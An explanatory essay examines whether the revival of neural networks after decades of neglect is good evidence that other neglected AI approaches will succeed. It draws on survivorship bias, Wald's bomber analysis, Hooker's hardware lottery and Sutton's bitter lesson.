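# Survivorship bias and the neural network revival as a model for neglected AI approaches

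## The revival of neural networks and the problem of counting only survivors

Neural networks are the family of methods behind almost all of today's leading AI systems. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented an early and famous one, the perceptron, in 1958, but for much of the next half-century most AI researchers worked on something else. The field came back to neural networks in the 2010s, after a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

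People who work on other unfashionable approaches to AI often cite this history to argue that if the field misjudged neural networks for so long, it may be misjudging their approach too. Critics reply that neural networks are the one case everybody remembers, and that few people talk about the approaches that fell out of favour and never recovered. They call this mistake survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from successes while the failures are missing from the sample.

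An approach here means a family of AI methods that share a basic mechanism. It is neglected when most of the field, its funders or its leading venues have set it aside while a minority keeps working on it.

### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a function θ:

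output = θ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

In the early machines, θ was a step function, so the unit gave 1 if the sum was above zero and 0 otherwise. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

A single unit of this kind can only divide its inputs with a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat plane). It therefore can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, because no straight line separates the two true cases from the two false ones. A network with two layers can. One unit in the first layer detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit fires when it receives the first signal without the second. Early researchers struggled to get networks with several layers to learn such weights on their own.

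### Two declines and two returns

Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy paid for, had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 units, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff trained a single unit by gradient descent, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) collects the recollections of people from these groups, who agree that nobody had a reliable way to train more than one layer at a time. Part of the problem was the step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump, so a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Widrow and Hoff avoided this for one unit by measuring the error before the step, but they could not extend the method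 to two layers.

The usual account ends this first period in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of such networks. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* gives the popular version, in which the book led most researchers to neglect the field while a few clung on. The article misstates the famous example, giving the impossible function as "x OR y", which a single unit can compute, instead of XOR. Liu calls the XOR story a myth, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function of this sort.

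Participants disagreed about what caused the decline. Minsky credited the book. He said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before it, and that "our book put a stop to those". Michael Arbib, who worked on models of the brain, thought that money and fashion had already moved to symbolic AI, which gives a machine explicit facts and rules. The dates somewhat support Arbib's account. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) puts the start of the decline at about 1965, as the main research centres turned away from neural networks. The Stanford Research Institute group moved to symbolic methods, and Widrow moved to signal filtering. Rosenblatt's group ran short of funds, and he died in 1971.

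In the official history, the perceptrons debate had shown that researchers had to abandon neural networks. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) traces that reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. Olazaran adds that the official history changed again after the revival of the late 1980s. Papert (1988) had already remarked that the standard version gave him a part in "a romantic story". A dramatic fall makes the return more impressive, and anyone who sees this history used as a precedent is probably reading a retold version.

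Neural networks came back in the 1980s with backpropagation. This procedure works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to it. It needs units with a smooth activation function θ instead of a step function. Paul Werbos had worked it out in the early 1970s for his Harvard doctorate, but he only managed to publish it in 1982, and it became widely known in 1986 through David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Networks of the time had around 10,000 weights and four layers.

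Liu dates a second decline in interest to 1990–2010 and notes that no controversy explains it. IEEE Spectrum describes a decade in which neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was academically fashionable, because both seemed to have failed. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train deep networks (networks with many layers) one layer at a time, and the label "deep learning" spread over the following years. AlexNet, which Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky wrote to run on graphics chips, had a 15 percent error rate in the 2012 contest, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The next year, almost every entrant used a neural network. IEEE Spectrum attributes the long wait to a shortage of data and computing power.

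### How neglected they were

Neural networks were less neglected than the story suggests, especially during their second decline. US banks used networks developed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs to read checks. The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, which began in 1987, met every year throughout that decline, although much of its programme moved to other kinds of machine learning. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme led by Hinton.

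Still, the low esteem seems to have been real. Liu reproduces part of a 2021 interview with Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, in which the interviewer recalls a conversation with the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller in "maybe 2003". He remembers her saying that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. One person's memory of a remark made about eighteen years earlier is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, researchers were setting aside the method that performed best. Norvig agreed that the results should have been a hint.

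Some researchers held neural networks in low esteem even during the approach's supposed first heyday. Nils Nilsson recalled that in 1961 a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute warned him that joining the institute's neural network work could damage his reputation.

By the definition above, neural networks still count as neglected in the 1990s and 2000s, but they had an annual conference, a commercial product and some grants. Plenty of approaches continue for decades with that level of support. Advocates of an approach that has none of these things would need a further argument before they could cite neural networks as a precedent.

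### What Wald wrote about bombers

The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a popular story from the Second World War. In the story, the US military wanted to armour its bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes, but the statistician Abraham Wald told the officers to armour the places with few holes, because planes hit there had not come back. The story usually appears with a picture of an aeroplane covered in red dots, which are invented. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traces the picture to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web design conferences, who put the dots on an aircraft outline in about 2005.

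Wald did work on the problem, in eight memoranda for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of the legend and held that Wald said nothing about what the military should do. That is slightly too strong, because the last memorandum, reprinted in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald 1980), ends by suggesting that such results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". W. Allen Wallis, who ran the group, also recalled in 1980 that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman quotes this recollection in a postscript and concedes that his indignation was overblown. The reasoning is therefore Wald's, but there is no record of him correcting the generals.

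The memoranda are more useful than the legend, because they set out what one has to know besides the damage on the survivors. In one invented example Wald takes a mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9 percent of the surface but carry only 19.3 percent of those hits. From the number of planes sent out and the numbers that came back with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, he estimates that a plane survives any single hit with probability 0.85. He then corrects that figure for each part:

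chance of surviving a hit on a part = (the part's share of hits on returning planes ÷ its share of all hits) × overall chance of surviving a hit

He assumes that hits fall in proportion to area. The chance of surviving a hit to the engines is then (0.193 ÷ 0.269) × 0.85 = 0.61, so such a hit brings the plane down 39 percent of the time. For the fuselage, which has more hits than its area would predict, the chance of being brought down by a hit is 5 percent.

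The returning planes alone could not have provided this, as Wald shows with an extreme case. Suppose the returning planes have hits in only one of two areas. The enemy could be missing the other area every time, or every hit there could be fatal, and the survivors would look the same either way. To tell which is true, an analyst needs to know where bullets land on planes in general, from the dispersion of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets.

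### Two probabilities

Wald's correction is an application of Bayes' theorem, and it carries over to AI approaches almost unchanged. Put "succeeded" for "came back" and "was once neglected" for "took a hit in the engine":

P(success, given neglect) = P(neglect, given success) ÷ P(neglect) × P(success)

The probability that a successful approach was once neglected is easy to confuse with the probability that a neglected approach will succeed, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten approaches have succeeded and that the field once neglected eight of them. The chance that a successful approach was once neglected is then 80 percent, which sounds encouraging to anyone working on a neglected one. But the chance that a neglected approach succeeds depends on how many the field has neglected in all. With the same list of successes, that chance is 40 percent (8 in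 20) if the field has neglected 20 approaches, and 2 percent if it has neglected 400.

Neglect may also be unrelated to success. Suppose that 160 of 200 approaches were neglected, and that eight of the ten successes came from those 160. The success rate is then 5 percent both for the neglected approaches and for the other 40.

Estimating how often neglected approaches succeed requires a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. The share of those cases that succeed is the base rate. Neural networks are one success, but the rest of the class is harder to assemble because few historians study failed approaches. Cyc is one documented case. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give a machine common sense by writing it down as rules, and by 2017 his team had 24.5 million of them. IEEE Spectrum judged in 2021 that it was still nowhere near general intelligence. Wald's problem was easier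 in one respect, because the loss of a bomber was final, whereas an approach that has not succeeded yet might still do so after the count ends. Statisticians call this censoring.

A base rate also depends on what counts as coming back. A revival, the return of a neglected approach, can take three grades:

- Dominant method, as with neural networks after 2012.
- Component of other systems. IEEE Spectrum mentions a robotic hand from OpenAI that solved a Rubik's cube using neural networks together with symbolic AI.
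- Niche use, as with Widrow's single unit, which found a lasting place in noise filtering, or the check readers of the 1990s.

Neglected approaches presumably find niche uses far more often than they take over a field. If niche uses count as revivals, the revival rate doesn't measure how likely an approach is to become the next deep learning.

### Three claims the revival might support

The most modest claim is that neglected ideas can be good. One example is enough to establish this, and survivorship bias doesn't undermine it, because the claim isn't about how many neglected ideas are good.

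The claim that neglected ideas are *often* good is about a base rate. The revival of neural networks on its own is almost no evidence for that claim, since people chose to discuss it because it succeeded.

A separate claim is that neglected ideas that succeed do so suddenly, which could be true even if hardly any succeed. The usual reason for expecting this is an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as cheap computing power, that accumulates until a method can exploit it. A late-arriving method would then improve very fast because the resources to scale it up would already exist. Evidence for the claim would be a discontinuity, a jump in some measure of progress, with its size expressed in years of earlier progress. Whether there is a jump can depend on the measure. Researchers turned their attention to neural networks within about a year of AlexNet, but banks had been using them to read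 checks since the 1990s.

If neglected ideas can be good, unpopularity alone is not a reason to dismiss an approach. But expecting a particular neglected approach to win requires evidence that such approaches succeed fairly often, or specific evidence about that one. The possibility of a sudden payoff matters most to people who want warning, because an approach could go from obscurity to dominance before they had time to prepare.

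## The case that the revival is a precedent for other neglected approaches

The neural network revival can show how a good approach came to look like a bad one, though a single example can't show that neglected approaches often succeed. If the same cause is still at work, other good approaches may look bad today. The best-known argument of this kind is Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker, then at Google Brain, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas may lose as a result, and she thinks neural networks did for decades.

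### How a good idea came to look like a failure

Hooker observes that a breakthrough in computing needs many things to go right at once and can fail if any one of them is missing. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a programmable machine in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Other people rediscovered his main concepts, such as conditional branching, about a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work. The failure of Babbage's project was therefore weak evidence about the quality of his design.

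Hooker's main example, neural networks, follows the same pattern. She dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963. By 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues had combined it with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. AlexNet, a network of this kind, came more than twenty years later.

Hooker attributes most of the delay to hardware. To compute one layer of a network, a computer multiplies every input by a separate weight for every unit, so 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units require a million multiplications for a single example. Mathematicians write this as one matrix product:

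y = Wx

Here x is the list of inputs, and each row of W holds the weights of one unit. None of the million multiplications depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough arithmetic circuits could do them all at once. But a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, carries out instructions largely in sequence. It also fetches numbers from memory through a single channel, which limits its speed when the matrices are large.

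In the early 1980s, researchers argued that neural networks needed massively parallel machines, and some tried to build them. Most of the unusual computers that reached users, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic programs of symbolic AI better than neural networks. Chips designed for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but they didn't last because every new version needed custom silicon and had too few buyers to pay for it. General-purpose chips improved so predictably that manufacturers had little reason to risk making anything else.

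The obstacle went away for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Companies had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and animation, which require doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to use these chips to multiply the matrices of neural networks. Hooker calls this a fluke. If she is right, the date of the revival depended a lot on the market for games, and we can't infer from it when neural networks became a good idea.

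Hooker makes a similar point about software. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules. Writing a neural network in either was awkward, and she thinks this helped symbolic AI stay popular for as long as it did.

She overstates the hardware limits when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train deep networks with multiple layers on CPUs. The networks of the 1980s had four layers, and LeCun's were reading checks for banks in the 1990s. A safer claim is that the hardware kept networks small and experiments slow.

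### The same experiment on different machines

Hooker illustrates the effect of GPUs with two experiments. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats. A year later, she writes, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues described the Google experiment in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011) and presented it at a conference the following year. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million images from the internet, using 1,000 machines for three days. Parts of the network learned to respond to human faces, human bodies and cat faces, although nobody had labelled the images.

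Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the result with commodity parts and a similar network of about 1.8 billion weights. The network's best unit told faces from other images with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for guessing. They used three servers, each with four GPUs and two four-core processors. That makes 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs, so Hooker's figures seem to describe a single server, with its two processors counted as two cores. *Deep Image* (2015) also reports three servers with four GPUs each. The corrected comparison is still very lopsided, at three machines against 1,000, and both groups needed only a few days.

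Because the method stayed nearly the same, this is close to a controlled test of the hardware. GPUs made the experiment much cheaper, but it was already possible on CPUs, as Google had shown. The price still matters for Hooker's argument because few researchers can try an idea that takes a thousand machines. Coates and colleagues noted that most of their field lacked those resources.

They also had to change the network to fit the chip. Their first GPU code ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then arranged the units in blocks, with every unit in a block taking input from the same patch of the image, which turned most of the work into ordinary matrix multiplication. This raised the speed of the main steps to between 700 and 885 billion operations per second. An approach that couldn't be adjusted in this way would presumably have gained less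 from the same chips.

More computing power did not guarantee better results either. When Coates and colleagues used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion weights, its best units did worse than those of the smaller network. Accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.5 percent on faces, from 80.2 to 74.5 percent on upper bodies, and from 73.0 to 69.4 percent on cats. They wrote that they had not yet found the algorithms and architecture to use the larger size well.

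According to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), researchers in the 1980s could not demonstrate what deep networks could do because they lacked data as well as computing power. Even with a modern GPU, they would have had no internet from which to download 10 million images. This fits Hooker's general point that an idea needs many things at once, but it makes the precedent harder to use, because an approach that gets the right hardware may still lack something else.

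### Whether today's hardware hides other ideas

Hooker believes that new hardware lotteries are becoming more likely. General-purpose chips no longer improve as quickly as they did, so companies have turned to specialised ones, mostly designed for the matrix multiplications used in neural networks. She estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A manufacturer can justify this only for a use that will last more than three years, which favours methods that already have commercial demand. Approaches that rely on other operations then have to run on chips that handle them badly. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, which Paul Barham and Michael Isard found difficult to run efficiently on such chips in 2019.

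*The Grand Illusion* (2023), by Mince, Dinh and colleagues including Hooker, measured one part of the difficulty of leaving the standard tools. It examined TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, three popular libraries of ready-made functions for building machine learning systems. It tested how well those functions work on a GPU and on a tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own chip for neural networks.

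Each library has about 1,100 to 2,900 functions. Mince and colleagues ranked them by how often they appear in public code, then took the 20 most common and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. Removing overlaps and functions they couldn't test left 63 to 65 per library. They adapted the library's own tests for each function, ran them on both chips and averaged the time over three runs. The failures below include functions that passed only some of their tests, and the last column covers only tests that ran on both chips.

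| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU | Ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

About 81 percent of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU, and one sorting function went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948. Popular functions were no less likely to fail than obscure ones, and 46 percent of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. Replacing the GPU with a newer model made almost no difference to the failure rates. JAX did much better than the others, which Mince and colleagues attribute to its developers designing it with TPUs in mind.

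These are serious problems for a move between two chips that both run mainstream neural networks, and someone with a more unusual method might well face worse ones. But Mince and colleagues did not test any neglected approach. They timed short functions, and they acknowledge that real training runs, which are longer, could behave differently. They also tried only two models of each kind of chip, with software that is now more than three years old. Their results support Hooker's claim that leaving the standard tools is hard, but they can't show how many good ideas have failed because of it.

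### Who draws the comparison today

Neuromorphic engineers, who design chips that imitate features of the brain, have compared their field directly to deep learning. In a box in their *Nature* review, *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) write that both fields "endured long periods of limited success" and that neuromorphic systems now "stand on the cusp of their own 'AlexNet moment'". They suggest that progress may depend on finding the right specialised hardware, as AlexNet depended on GPUs. They add that the breakthrough could come from a small neuromorphic system, since AlexNet needed only two GPUs. The review's main text, however, leaves open whether the field is ready for such a moment.

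AlexNet ran on chips that already had a large market in video games, whereas neuromorphic engineers have to develop special chips first and then find buyers for them. The designers of neural network chips tried to do the same in the 1990s and failed. Hooker lists neuromorphic computing among the directions that will struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use. Kudithipudi and colleagues report that some neuromorphic chips are entering the early commercial market, so the position may be improving. Still, the failed chips of the 1990s resemble the neuromorphic case at least as closely as AlexNet does.

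Some advocates claim more than Hooker does. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*, another review of the field, cites her for the view that throughout the history of AI "precisely those approaches won for which there was suitable hardware". Hooker says only that hardware and software have often been decisive. Her account of symbolic AI also contradicts the stronger claim. Symbolic AI had suitable languages and machines for decades but, in her judgement, has yet to bear fruit, so suitable hardware isn't sufficient for an approach to win, though it may be necessary.

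Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind use the argument without favouring a particular alternative. Writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, they describe a circle in which nobody uses a different kind of hardware because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it. They doubt that a method that wasn't built around matrix multiplication would ever get a fair evaluation. They also present the opposing view, which they link to computer scientist Richard Sutton, that deep learning "won fair and square" because it kept improving with more computing power. They themselves prefer to make today's successful chips more flexible, and point out that the GPU could move from graphics to science because it was general enough to do both.

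People who want to bring back symbolic AI don't always rely on the precedent. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) covers the debate over neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of its most vocal advocates, describes a philosophical battle that is now going his way. No one in the article appeals to the neural network revival. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI cite results instead. Jiayuan Mao, who recently finished a doctorate at MIT, says that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy in answering questions about objects in a scene, and that her hybrid system needs a tenth as many.

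The revival would be an awkward precedent for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI had good tools in its best years, so a lack of suitable hardware doesn't easily explain its decline, although hybrids may now need new chips to run efficiently, according to Scientific American. It is also doubtful that hybrids are neglected. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 what it would take to reach human-level intelligence, most said a heavy dose of symbolic AI. LeCun, who kept working on neural networks when they were out of favour, is sceptical and has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

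### What the precedent does for an approach that has failed so far

If Hooker is right about neural networks, failure on unsuitable hardware should count for little against an approach. An invented example shows how little. Suppose that 5 percent of neglected approaches would work well on hardware that suited them, and that the rest would not work on any hardware. Take an approach that has had suitable hardware and has failed so far. If a good approach would have failed by now 20 percent of the time, and a bad one always fails, the chance that this one is good drops from 5 percent to about 1 percent:

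(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.01

Now suppose that the hardware was unsuitable, so that even a good approach would have failed 95 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 4.8 percent, just below the 5 percent at the start, so the failure was almost no evidence against the approach. Unsuitable hardware is a reason to discount the failure, but not to count it in the approach's favour. Someone who thought the approach unlikely to work before hearing about its failure should still think so.

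The precedent also gives no basis for the 5 percent. Historians can tell that hardware held back Babbage's machine and neural networks because the ideas in both later succeeded. An idea that lacked suitable hardware but would have failed anyway leaves no such evidence. Hooker acknowledges a version of this problem when she discusses whether today's hardware can keep up with entirely new research directions. She writes that the data points are limited and that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of whether an idea would succeed on different hardware. She also says she isn't trying to convince anyone that deep neural networks are the wrong path.

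Her recommendations are consistent with this caution. She wants to make it cheaper to try different combinations of hardware, software and algorithms, through sustained public and private funding for new hardware, programming languages that work across different chips, and tools that show researchers how their algorithms interact with the hardware they run on. These proposals make sense if some neglected ideas might be good and nobody knows which, so they don't depend on any particular approach succeeding as neural networks did.

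An advocate of a particular approach needs to show that hardware is what holds it back. For neural networks, some of the evidence was available well before GPUs. Researchers had said in the early 1980s what kind of machine they needed, and small networks were useful in banks by the 1990s. An advocate today could likewise name the operations that current chips handle badly and show that the approach does well on problems small enough to solve on slow hardware. If it does badly even there, hardware is a less convincing explanation. This test would miss any approach whose advantages appear only at large scale, which was partly true of neural networks.

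## The case that the revival was an exception, and the case for judging approaches by their properties

One reply to people who cite neural networks as a precedent is that the revival was an exception, remembered because it succeeded. If so, forecasters should expect less of neglected approaches in general. Another reply is that forecasters should judge an approach by how it works and what it needs, not by whether it is neglected. If those properties matter more than popularity, they may help forecasters tell good approaches from bad ones.

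### How missing failures make a gamble look wise

Jerker Denrell, who taught organisational behaviour at Stanford, studied how managers learn by watching other companies. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), he pointed out that managers can watch only the companies that survived, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. A risky practice can then seem to improve performance even if it makes no difference across all companies, including the ones that closed.

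The same thing could happen with research groups. Suppose that 100 groups use mainstream methods and each gets results worth 10 points. Another 100 groups each bet on a neglected approach. Ten of them get results worth 100 points and the other 90 get nothing, so both kinds of group average 10 points. But those 90 groups close down, and nobody writes about them. The remaining groups with neglected approaches average 100 points, so those approaches look ten times as good as mainstream ones.

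It would look just as good if neglected approaches were much worse. The last row of the table shows the case where only two of the 100 succeed.

| | Groups at the start | Average of all groups | Groups that survive | Average of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream methods | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Neglected, 10 succeed | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Neglected, 2 succeed | 100 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

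Only the number of survivors changes, and an observer who doesn't know how many groups started can't make much of that number.

The example also shows how researchers could underrate neglected approaches. When ten of the 100 groups succeed, a neglected approach is as good a bet on average as the mainstream, but the other 90 groups see theirs fail. Researchers who went by their colleagues' typical experience would conclude that neglected approaches are worthless.

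Denrell applied the same reasoning to how organisations divide their resources. Among survivors, putting everything into one project will look better than dividing the money among several. He told Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought these qualities were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". He also said that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't. A complete record of failures would not fully solve this problem, because historians might describe the same behaviour differently depending on how it ended.

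Success stories can influence people even when they know the examples were selected. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked people recruited online to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar startup. Some participants first saw five successful founders who had graduated, and others saw five who had dropped out. Both groups saw the same companies, each of which had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders. Everyone who saw examples also read, and had to acknowledge, that there were plenty of counterexamples. Participants who saw the dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than those who saw the graduates.

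The participants had little other information and stood to win only a dollar for a correct bet, so a research funder who knows the field might be harder to sway. But Lifchits and colleagues expect real success stories to have more influence than the ones in their study, which were only lists of names, and the story of the neural network revival has more detail than that.

### Right about the future, wrong about the date

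In Denrell's account, many of the missing failures were gambles that didn't pay off. In *Timing Technology*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes another kind of failure, in which people had the right idea too early. He read Stewart Brand's 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab about three decades after it came out and found its predictions "remarkably accurate". But few of the people in the book became rich from them, because they were usually some years early or late and somebody else succeeded with the same idea. For example, the company General Magic envisioned small networked touchscreen devices in about 1989, but Apple and Google made the money from smartphones.

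Virtual reality took even longer. Gwern writes that people clearly foresaw it in the 1950s. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blamed the long run of failures on the price of components such as sensors, displays and batteries. Palmer Luckey's company Oculus finally made a popular headset, and Facebook bought the company in 2014 for about $2.3 billion. Luckey said that someone could have built his device for about $500 in mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. If Lanier and Luckey are both right, the parts were too expensive for decades, and then hardly anyone noticed for several years after they became cheap enough.

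People can also draw the wrong lesson from an early failure. Videophones appeared at the 1964 New York World's Fair and didn't catch on. A common explanation was that nobody wanted to put on make-up before answering a call. By 2012 Gwern was watching his aunt make video calls on her phone, and he concluded that the early devices just hadn't been good enough.

This partly helps advocates of neglected approaches. If good ideas often fail several times before they succeed, past failure is weaker evidence against an idea. Gwern holds that no number of failures can prove that a good idea should never be tried again, although the attempts should become less frequent. But he gives advocates no reason to think their approach is about to succeed. He thinks timing is much harder to predict than the eventual outcome, because progress depends on bottlenecks that nobody can foresee in enough detail. A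 researcher could therefore be right about an approach and still spend a whole career on it too early.

Gwern may be too confident that outcomes are foreseeable. He checked the forecasts of one famous laboratory, and most of his other examples are products that people eventually bought. Someone who foresaw a product that never arrived is unlikely to appear in a list like this. His examples are therefore better evidence that correct visionaries get the date wrong than that visionaries are usually correct.

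### Sutton's bitter lesson

Storytellers choose which successes to talk about and which of their features to highlight. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with 17 imaginary successes, six of which share some feature. A storyteller can pick five of the 17, including four with the feature, and make it look like a key to success, even though it is more common among the failures in the example. The neural networks of the 1990s were neglected, but they also took inspiration from the brain, learned from examples and used arithmetic that could run in parallel. We can't tell from the revival alone which of these features mattered.

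Richard Sutton (2019) chose a different feature in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton's explanation starts with the falling price of computing. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This works in the short run, and researchers find it satisfying. But much more computing power becomes available soon afterwards, and the built-in knowledge tends to make the system too complicated to use it. A more general method then overtakes the system. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more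 computation: search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning.

Some invented numbers show why researchers might keep choosing the wrong method. Suppose that a system full of expert knowledge scores 60 on some test and gains 1 point with every doubling of computing power. A general method scores 40 but gains 5 points per doubling. After n doublings they are equal when

60 + n = 40 + 5n

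which gives n = 5. If computing power doubles every two years, the general method needs ten years to catch up. In a three-year project it loses badly, and a sensible researcher who needs results would set it aside.

Sutton's main examples come from four fields:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.
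- Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play as well as search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods called hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge and more computation, improved on them much later.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that researchers had specified.

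If Sutton is right, the revival of neural networks wasn't exceptional, because other methods had also succeeded by using more computation. His account also explains why some of the winners were unpopular beforehand, since a method that works well only with much more computation will look poor until that computation is available. But it doesn't support the many neglected approaches that don't improve with computation. Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense as rules, is the sort of project he thinks doesn't work in the long run.

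Critics say that Sutton overstates his case. Scientific American gives the example of Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Stockfish is a problem for the view that neural networks alone are enough, but less of a problem for Sutton's view, because going through a tree of moves is search, which he favours. He is less receptive to hybrids that depend on hand-written knowledge. In the same article, which first appeared in Nature, he said that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

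### What Sutton says about language models

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Sutton himself is doubtful. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects them to run short of such data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

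Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and noted that such models, after further training by reinforcement learning, had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the system can have a clear goal of finding a proof, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions. He accepted that people could start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said this had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become psychologically locked into their first approach.

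The disagreement between Sutton and Patel is narrower than it sounds. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton is criticizing systems that can't evaluate what they produce. He thinks systems that get this feedback can make real discoveries, and his examples include AlphaProof, which works on mathematical proofs, and the programming tool Claude Code, which is built on a language model. If products like Claude Code keep improving, Patel could say that language models were the right foundation, while Sutton could credit the feedback.

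Sutton also has a stake in the outcome, because he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously from experience. According to the summary of their interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

A method can improve with more computing power and still run out of something else it needs. Language models need text as well as chips, and Sutton's prediction depends on text becoming the limit. A forecaster who looked only at how a method responds to more computing power would miss this.

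### Four questions about any approach

Sutton's argument and Gwern's examples suggest four questions a forecaster can ask about any approach, popular or not. An input is anything the approach needs, such as computing power, data or a certain kind of chip.

1. Does the approach improve with more computation?
2. Does it work at small scale?
3. Has anyone identified the missing input?
4. Is that input getting cheaper?

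To answer the first question, researchers would have to run the method at several sizes and measure how much it gains from each increase. In the chess-like example above, the scores of 60 and 40 favour the wrong method, and only the gains per doubling show which method will end up ahead. A single disappointing run doesn't answer the question either. The largest network that Coates and colleagues trained did worse than their smaller one, but later researchers found ways to make large networks work.

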